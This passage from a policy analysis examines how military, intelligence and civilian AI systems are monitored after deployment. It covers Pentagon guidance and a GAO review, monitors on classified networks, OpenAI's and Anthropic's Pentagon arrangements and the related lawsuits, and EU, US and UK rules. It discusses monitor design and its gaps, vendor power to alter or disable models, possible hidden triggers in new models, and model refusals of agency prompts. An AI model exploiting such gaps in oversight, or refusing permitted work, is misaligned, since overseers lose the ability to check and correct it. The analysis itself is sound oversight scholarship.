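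To judge how well people reviewed the software's proposed targets in Iran, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they took, what they saw and how many targets they rejected. A low rejection rate could mean either that the software was accurate or that people approved whatever it proposed. Realistic exercises with planted errors could distinguish between these explanations without endangering anyone.

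### The Pentagon's guidance on monitoring

The directive requires the armed services to watch for changes to a weapon, or to the conditions it works in, that call for more testing. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewers must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" for changes in its environment, its input data and its use. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data afterwards.

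A separate toolkit for "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI, goes further. Tradewind's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks teams to monitor continuously for drift, changes in operational context, human error, misuse and loss of skill. It also asks them to check whether the original task still makes sense and whether people have started using the system for something new. In the warehouse example, teams would test whether the detector still recognises missile stores and whether analysts can still find one without it.

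The toolkit also recommends that teams have procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that they set conditions for retiring it. Teams should record near misses in a shared repository so that other projects can learn from them. A near miss might be a case where the system proposes striking a hospital and an analyst rejects the proposal in time. If such cases are not shared, ten commands could each reject the same kind of mistake without anyone realising that the software keeps making it.

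This guidance is sensible and applies to targeting tools as well as weapons. Its main weakness is that it calls for procedures without setting an alert threshold, a review interval or a deadline for repairs. A team could comply by writing a plan it doesn't have the staff to carry out.

### What GAO found

For its review of Responsible AI (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five armed services within the department, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

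Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. The other survey results, as given in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), were also mixed:

| Finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
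| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said none of the requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 |

The "don't know" answers are less alarming if a project is at an early stage, as some were. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the principles come from a memo and are not binding. The seven positive answers, however, describe what officials expected to happen, which is weaker evidence than a record of monitoring. The four respondents who had identified no operational risks may deserve more concern than the six who had, since a team that has found no risks doesn't know what to monitor.

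Some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force reported that it could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO warned that its results can't be generalised to the whole department. Its ten cases are under 3% of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. If GAO had chosen the ten at random, uncertain answers in three of the ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It did not choose them at random, so the uncertainty is greater still. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show how the January 2026 strategy or the Iran campaign affected monitoring, although GAO updated its descriptions of the cases to March 2026.

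The department's central Responsible AI Division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. If three people had to follow 378 uses, each would have 126. In practice, the armed services and agencies are responsible for most of the work, but some of them told GAO that they needed more expert help to do it.

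The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it should meet or who is responsible for what.

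GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR. Eight days is too short to judge its response, and an older recommendation provides better evidence. GAO had previously asked the department for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department partially agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on it.

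### Speed and the capacity to evaluate

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Under the strategy, the department should use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military use.

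NPR reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this approach by arguing that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The case for speed is serious because an enemy may adopt a better model first, and soldiers who wait for a new tool keep using an older one that may make more mistakes. If a new model is better at distinguishing a missile store from a school, delay can also lead to civilian deaths. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal.

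They object that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff, equipment and legal capacity to match. Older military AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas a general-purpose model does many tasks and changes often. By May 2026, eight AI suppliers were cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, up from one. If each released a major model every three months and the 30-day rule applied to all of them, evaluators would receive 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days.

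Some of Kane and Chaudhry's evidence is less convincing. They cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which models gave invented answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions. Its 2025 results predate current models, and answering trivia from memory is a poor guide to how well a system interprets drone video. They also attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but the memorandum's public text sets no such deadline for deploying models and instead calls for making them available "without delay". They are right that the memorandum names no single office responsible for assurance, though it assigns parts of that work to named officials.

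Whether to adopt a new model immediately or test it first depends on how likely it is to be worse than the current one. Suppose the current model makes 1,000 proposals a day, of which 4% are wrong. If the new model is wrong 3% of the time, each day of delay adds ten wrong proposals. If it is wrong 6% of the time, each day of use adds 20. Immediate adoption would produce fewer errors on average only if the chance that the new model is worse were below one in three.

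A test would remove much of the guesswork. On 1,000 cases with known answers, the better model would make about 30 errors and the worse one about 60, a difference that chance would rarely hide. Software could run such a test in hours if the cases already existed, but assembling them takes much longer because experts have to establish what each image showed. The 30-day rule is therefore more reasonable for tasks that already have a set of cases than for tasks where evaluators must build one. Measuring rare errors would still require far larger tests.

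Commands could also run a silent trial, as hospitals do, with the new model running in the background alongside the old one. The trial would include current enemy tactics and sensors, which an old set of test cases might miss. It requires computing power and expert time, and a command in the middle of a war may be short of both.

Replacing AI models quickly conflicts most directly with the rules for autonomous weapons. If a new model changes an approved weapon's algorithms so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon, the 2023 directive requires senior review before development and again before fielding. Both reviews would be hard to fit into 30 days. The department could shorten the reviews, seek waivers or leave the approved model in place while other users receive the new one. Keeping the approved model is the most cautious choice for a weapon that selects its own targets,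 if monitoring shows the model still works.

Pressure for speed is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 officials set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The reported milestones cover guidance for the armed forces, robotics careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander. To keep evaluation from falling further behind, the department would also need to set a date by which the command must have test cases, monitoring staff and someone with the authority to withdraw a system.

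## Monitoring on classified networks

Secrecy interferes with every step of monitoring. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise foreign naval documents on an air-gapped Top Secret network. One navy starts writing the month before the day, so 03/04 now means 4 March instead of 3 April. The model keeps reading dates the old way, and its summaries put ships at sea on the wrong days. The agency usually can't send the model's developer examples of the problem, whereas a hospital with a similar problem could send a few with the names removed. The CAISI workshops that Rao and colleagues describe left monitoring behind an air gap as an open practical question.

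### From the log to the repair

The agency's log has the same classification as the documents, because Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who extracts or summarises classified information to carry its marking over to the new text. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new. The log may therefore need protection even if no single entry does, since a year of ordinary questions about one harbour could show that the agency is watching it.

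Reviewers need a clearance, a need to know and, in this case, the ability to read the language. Need-to-know rules often split them into groups that can't see each other's work. Suppose ten teams use the model and each checks 20 of its own summaries a week. If the share of wrong summaries rises from 4% to 12%, a control chart of all 200 checks has a 95% chance of an alert in the first week, the same as the bleed detector's. A team that charts only its own 20 checks needs at least four errors for an alert and has a 21% chance of finding that many. At least one of the ten teams will probably get an alert that week. But the ten charts together also produce a false alarm about every 14 weeks, and the teams can't compare cases to find out whether they share a fault.

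Pooling each team's counts would solve much of this problem. Teams could report how many summaries they checked and how many were wrong, and a central office could chart the totals without seeing the documents.

Finding the cause is harder, because the people who understand the model best often can't see what went wrong. Anthropic supplies US national security agencies with dedicated models called Claude Gov. It can't view the Pentagon's prompts to them, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

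Someone has to carry the developer's fix across the air gap, typically on a disc that security staff have checked. Suppose the date fault spoils 20 summaries a day. If the developer writes a fix in two days but testing, approval and delivery take another 15, the fault spoils 340 summaries, 300 of them after the fix was written. Staff who knew the cause could act sooner by adding a note about the navy's dates to the model's instructions. Changing the model itself is more work, because Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and testers have to start again with the new model.

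When an AI model fails on a classified network, another agency using the same model may have the same fault and never hear about it. The network's users can still learn from reports of AI failures in hospitals and companies, but it is harder for people outside to learn from failures on the network.

### What agencies can do instead

A monitor can instead run inside the network, where software can score every prompt without sending any text out. Claude Gov has a limited version that records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, so they can prevent harm only if someone in the government reads them and acts. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would also miss the date fault, because nobody is asking the model for anything dangerous. The monitor's own updates also arrive late, because it is behind the air gap too.

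Cleared vendor staff can read the cases and know how the model works, so using them is the closest alternative to sending the developer the log. But getting clearance is slow. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In that time, a developer that releases a model every three months would release six. Cleared staff also can't describe a classified case to the uncleared colleagues who built the model, and they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company whose product they are judging.

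Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every update needs no outside help. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines from other models and with people's answers. A classified test set has an advantage over a public one because its questions are unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data. But a fixed set goes out of date, so analysts have to keep adding recent documents and checking the old answers. For example, the agency's old answer key lists 03/04 as 3 April, so the faulty model would pass and a corrected one would fail.

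Agencies can also send out sanitised summaries, which omit secret details. In the example, the developer might learn only that the model "sometimes misreads dates". It would test the model on day-first dates and fail to reproduce the fault, because the fault depended on which navy had changed its date format, and the agency had removed that detail. An analyst could instead write imitation documents about an invented navy, which works as long as they still trigger the fault.

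Another partial remedy is to monitor the same developer's model on unclassified work, but that version may differ from the one on the classified network. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude instead of one tailored for government, and the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts.

Officials normally approve a computer system's security for a fixed period and then review it again. Under continuous security authorisation, the approval stays in force as long as automated checks show that the system is still secure. This speeds up updates, but the checks don't test whether the system's output is accurate, so a system that passes them can still get dates wrong.

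Inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies, and congressional committees can look into classified programmes without depending on the vendor. But they usually do so after the event and rely heavily on what the agency tells them, which may be little. In one procurement case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work in March 2026, and the law required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six identical notices to committees, and the Northern District of California found that none of them discussed these measures.

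For the naval documents, the best combination is probably an automated monitor for misuse, pooled error counts and a test set that cleared analysts refresh every month. The agency can run all three without the developer, but only if it has enough cleared analysts to check the model's work as well as their own.

### OpenAI's agreement as a design

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and amended on 2 March, prohibits using the company's models in classified work for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI has chosen to stay involved after delivery and relies on cloud-only deployment, safeguards it runs itself, cleared staff and the contract to enforce these limits.

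Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in a data centre and never on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. The restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working link could in principle take orders from a model in a data centre, so the restriction makes autonomous weapons harder to build but not impossible. Software that proposes targets for people to approve can run entirely in a data centre, so the restriction doesn't prevent its use.

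OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers that flag suspect prompts or replies. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards and can run and update the classifiers itself. This should let it respond to new kinds of misuse faster than a supplier that hands over a finished model. But OpenAI doesn't say in the post what share of the traffic the classifiers examine, whether they block suspect requests or only record them, or who reads the results. It also gives no error rate, baseline or alert threshold. The safeguards are designed to catch forbidden uses, and only the cleared engineers would have much chance of noticing wrong dates.

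OpenAI describes its cleared safety researchers as "in the loop". Their stated job is to help improve the systems over time, which is closer to later review than to approving each output.

The contract is looser than the three limits suggest. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Current policy requires human judgment but not a person's approval of each strike. OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy can't loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published wording gives a date only for the Pentagon's weapons directive, and President Trump has since ordered an update of that directive, so the two sides could disagree about which policy applies.

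The March amendment adds a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A classifier can detect that an analyst has asked for a summary of phone records, but it may not be able to determine whose records they are, let alone what the analyst intends. The agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

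OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. This is a strong remedy in principle, but the company would first have to learn of the breach, and it might then have to withdraw a system that people depend on in a war.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can compare the contract excerpts with the law, but they can't tell whether the rest of the contract weakens the excerpts, how many requests the classifiers have flagged, or whether anyone has overruled the classifiers. The post also described more of a plan than a working system. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

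OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The court record makes a partial comparison possible:

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful purposes, with conditions on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions |
| Monitor | Records risk scores for prompts | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
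| Can the vendor see the results? | No | Apparently, since OpenAI says it can verify compliance |
| Can the monitor block a request? | No | Not stated |
| Vendor's role after delivery | Responds to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers help on site and improve the system |
| Main evidence | An Anthropic executive's declaration, which the government did not rebut | The company's own post |

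OpenAI is right that its design gives the vendor more means of enforcement. Anthropic's bans were stricter because they didn't depend on what Pentagon policy required, but the company had almost no way to learn whether anyone broke them.

Much less is public about the other suppliers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of cleared suppliers rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026, but we can't tell from that count who runs each company's safeguards or reads its logs. Their contracts probably all include "any lawful use" language, because the Pentagon's January strategy requires it in every contract for AI services. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the terms OpenAI has, but that doesn't show that any other company got them. If a supplier publishes no terms, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept a monitor, handed it over or dropped it.

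### A safeguard or a security risk?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about how much power a vendor should have over its model. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two in the table, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute involves many other issues, including free speech, but the important question for monitoring is whether a vendor's ability to watch and change its model protects people or endangers a military operation.

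The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the Pentagon's risk memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits only if the military called the company in real time. Having to make that call during a battle would be a real problem for a commander, whatever the company's motives.

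The Pentagon also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use.

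Anthropic says it lacks the power the Pentagon fears. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government later backed away from its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also presented its limits on Claude's use as safety advice. Amodei told the Pentagon that they reflected the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

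Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A model that stays fixed after delivery can't drift this way. If the model's accuracy falls anyway, as with the naval dates, the vendor isn't the cause, and removing the vendor's access would make the problem harder to diagnose.

The Pentagon has a stronger point about replacement models. During the appeal, the judges asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Anthropic can affect them before delivery because it trains them, though all the evidence suggests that it can't afterward. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that AI in three months would be totally different from today's. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic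 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the model a "fundamental black box". Testing each new model reduces the risk but can't rule out a hidden trigger.

That risk applies to every AI supplier, however. OpenAI can update its classifiers after delivery, so it appears to have more continuing power over its system than Anthropic had. If power alone made a vendor dangerous, OpenAI's arrangement should worry the Pentagon more. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has less reason to interfere because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. But the Pentagon would then be objecting to Anthropic's terms and trustworthiness, not to a vendor's power.

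Monitoring a model can also be separated from control over changes to it. Cleared vendor staff could examine flagged cases, while the Pentagon decided when a new model or classifier went live. The Pentagon would rerun its own tests first and keep the old version ready. This would protect an operation from a sudden change, but it wouldn't help if the vendor refused to supply the next model, so the Pentagon would also need a second supplier.

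The remaining disagreement is about what the safeguard should protect against. The government has good reason to want the vendor's help in guarding against a faulty model. But a monitor that only the government can read is a weak safeguard against misuse by the government itself. The Pentagon wants to remove the risk that a private company could check and obstruct lawful orders. For the public, however, that company may be one of the few parties that could notice an unlawful order.

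### The court rulings

Two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, the Northern District of California struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a law that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. The court found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. It saw no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

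On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

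The majority considered a bad motive unnecessary. It also dismissed the point that deployed models stay fixed, because the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, she read the law as covering deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor's open enforcement of its terms could count as a security threat.

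On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion remains in force until it acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

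The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could lawfully treat Anthropic as a risk. It did not decide whether vendor safeguards make classified AI safer, but its ruling may still affect those safeguards. A supplier that can block misuse now has reason to fear that the Pentagon will hold this ability against it if they have a dispute. Some suppliers may respond by giving up control over how agencies use their models, while others may accept broad terms and keep their technical safeguards, as OpenAI did.

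### The privacy of the logs

Full logs would make monitoring easier, but they would also be an attractive target for spies. Unlike documents, which show what an agency knows, analysts' questions show what it is still trying to find out. A foreign service that stole the naval analysts' log could learn which ships interested them and perhaps guess which of its own officials had been passing on documents.

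Logs can also expose people who have nothing to do with espionage. To check that nobody is using OpenAI's system to spy on Americans, a person or a program must examine requests that may contain Americans' private information. Automated classifiers reduce the number of human readers, but a person still has to review doubtful cases. If that person works for OpenAI, an employee of a private company will be reading government files about citizens.

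An agency can reduce these risks by keeping less text. Suppose 2,000 analysts each make 30 queries a day. A full log grows by 60,000 entries a day, or 15 million over 250 working days. If the agency keeps the text of only a random 1% and the 0.5% that its monitor flags, it stores about 900 full entries a day, or 225,000 a year. For the rest, it could keep only the time, the model version and any error code.

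Keeping less text makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault occurs six times a day and the monitor doesn't flag it, an example will enter the random sample only about once every 17 days. Investigators who later discover the fault will also have few old cases to study. Storing only risk scores, as Claude Gov's monitor does, protects privacy even more, but nobody can reread a prompt to check whether its score was right. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the text for a few weeks under strict access rules, record everyone who opens it, and then delete everything except the sample.

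The agency also has to decide whether managers may use the log to evaluate their staff. Analysts who expect this may stop asking the model doubtful or embarrassing questions, some of which would have revealed its faults.

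## Who is responsible for monitoring

Being responsible for monitoring an AI system can mean four different things:

- Doing the task: reading logs, checking samples and charting errors.
- Having authority: being able to pause, limit or withdraw the system.
- Answering for the result: explaining a failure to a court, a parliament or the public, and taking the blame or punishment.
- Paying for harm: compensating the people the system injured.

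Different people are often responsible for monitoring an AI system, shutting it down and answering for its failures. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to recommend whose payments to stop. An analyst tracks its errors, but only the agency's director can switch it off. If it wrongly cuts off 500 people, a minister answers to parliament and taxpayers fund the compensation. This arrangement can work as long as the analyst's warnings reach the director. It fails when the person blamed had neither the information nor the power to prevent the failure.

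### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

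One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators therefore believed it was shut, but they still received much of the blame.

Responsibility is harder to assign for the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and the remaining safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter drivers' complacency.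 Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver was supposed to watch and was able to brake, so she was partly to blame. But Uber decided how many people sat in the car, and it left her alone to do a job that people do badly, watching a system that nearly always works. The driver was prosecuted for the crash, while the company paid money. The term "moral crumple zone" is therefore best understood to mean blame out of proportion to control, and it can apply even when the operator made a real mistake.

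Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed AI oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". A benefits reviewer who has only 20 seconds per file is in this position. The manager who set that limit should answer for the errors the reviewer misses, because only the manager can change it.

### Paying for harm

A company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to look for them, but EU law on liability for AI failures is incomplete. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It can require companies to disclose evidence, and it lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

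The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient harmed by a defective scan reader could claim under it, but a person who lost only benefit payments would normally need another remedy, such as appealing the agency's decision.

Bauer argues that a provider can prove its human oversight works only by promising to pay if that oversight fails, but tests with planted errors can also provide evidence. The promise is also worth little if the provider has no money, and Bauer notes that some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026.

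### How the EU divides the work

Under the EU AI Act, the company that sells the finished benefits system is the provider and the agency is the deployer. According to SpringLex's *Article 72*, the provider must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks, and analyse data on the benefits system's performance throughout its life. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources.

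Providers must write a monitoring plan, but the EU has loosened the rules on its contents. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their own products, but plans are harder to compare because one provider may report missed cases while another reports only complaints.

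The deployer's duties appear in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Besides assigning competent overseers, a deployer must:

- monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk;
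- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The first duty depends heavily on the instructions. If they cover watching for crashes but not checking whether recommendations are right, the agency could follow them and still miss most errors. Keeping logs for six months, the legal minimum, can also be too short. The Mayo Clinic found the fault in its artery-outlining tool at an annual review, and by then a hospital that kept only the minimum could have deleted half the year's logs.

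Switching a system off can do more harm than leaving it on, and the duty to suspend may allow for this. The Act takes its definition of risk from product-safety law, where the test is whether the possible harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended use. A hospital could therefore argue for keeping an imperfect detector running if patients would be worse off without it.

### Reporting deadlines

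When a serious incident occurs, the provider has to report it to the authorities in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these outer limits:

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
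| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider can't reasonably delay it until the investigation is finished. Before informing the authorities, the provider also must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

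The authorities have seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. If the benefits system unlawfully stopped 30 people's payments a day and was reported on day 15, there would be 660 cases by the time the authorities responded on day 22. The agency's duty to suspend the system therefore protects claimants more than the reporting deadline does.

A deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the reporting duties. The Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without a reply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The final guidance was due in August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

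For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so if the brain-scan detector missed a bleed and the patient died, the death would be reported through the system for medical devices. A hospital needs to settle which reporting system applies before an incident, because ten days is a short time to work it out.

### The postponement

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

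- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits.
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Union's reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The guidance on monitoring plans is due only three months before the first date, so providers that wait for it will have little time to write their plans.

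The postponement covers Article 26 but does not name Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats monitoring and reporting as already in force for some Annex I products. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and those rules are also postponed.

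If the duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply now, a provider must report incidents that Article 26 does not require its customers to tell it about. The provider can avoid this problem by using its contracts to require customers to report these incidents to it.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model outside the new rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore use an old model indefinitely without the Act's monitoring duties. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve a design, even if monitoring shows that it needs improvement.

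### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), whether by a public body or a private company. The model that summarises naval documents for an intelligence agency would be outside the Act, as would a targeting tool that only armed forces use.

The word "exclusively" complicates mixed uses. Suppose a company sells one face-recognition system to an intelligence service and to the police. The police use is covered, so the company needs a monitoring plan for the product, but the intelligence service doesn't have to follow the rules for deployers when it uses the system for national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A counter-terrorism unit, for example,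 might do both kinds of work.

Even for police forces that are covered, Article 26's duties to monitor and report do not extend to sensitive operational data. This exemption protects investigations, but the provider may never see the cases that would explain why its system fails.

### American and British rules

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 makes the federal agency that uses an AI system responsible for monitoring it, whoever built it. For high-impact AI, the minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

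An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency reports waivers to OMB and reviews them every year. But the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to see monitoring as an obstruction.

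M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, meaning a government computer system used for intelligence, military command or classified work. The EU's exclusion depends on the AI's purpose, while the American one depends more on which computer system the AI is part of. Most agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not. GAO had to work from a classified list of more than 200 entries for its review of purchases.

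*JSP 936* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable military AI, covers systems from planning to use and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Naming a senior person makes it harder for each team to assume that another is responsible. But one officer can't follow dozens of systems without staff. The Pentagon's largely unfilled Responsible AI posts show how easily an organisation can create a role without providing the means to perform it.

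| | EU AI Act | US M-25-21 | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty falls on | Provider and deployer | Agency using the system | Ministry of Defence teams and named senior officers |
| Military and intelligence use | Excluded if that is the only purpose | Excluded if part of a national security system | Covers the ministry's own AI, but not the civilian intelligence agencies |
| Legal force | Law, with fines | Government policy | Internal policy |

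The table shows that the most secretive settings have the weakest binding law. JSP 936 covers defence uses that the EU excludes, but the ministry both writes the rules and checks whether it follows them.

### An agency, an integrator and a developer

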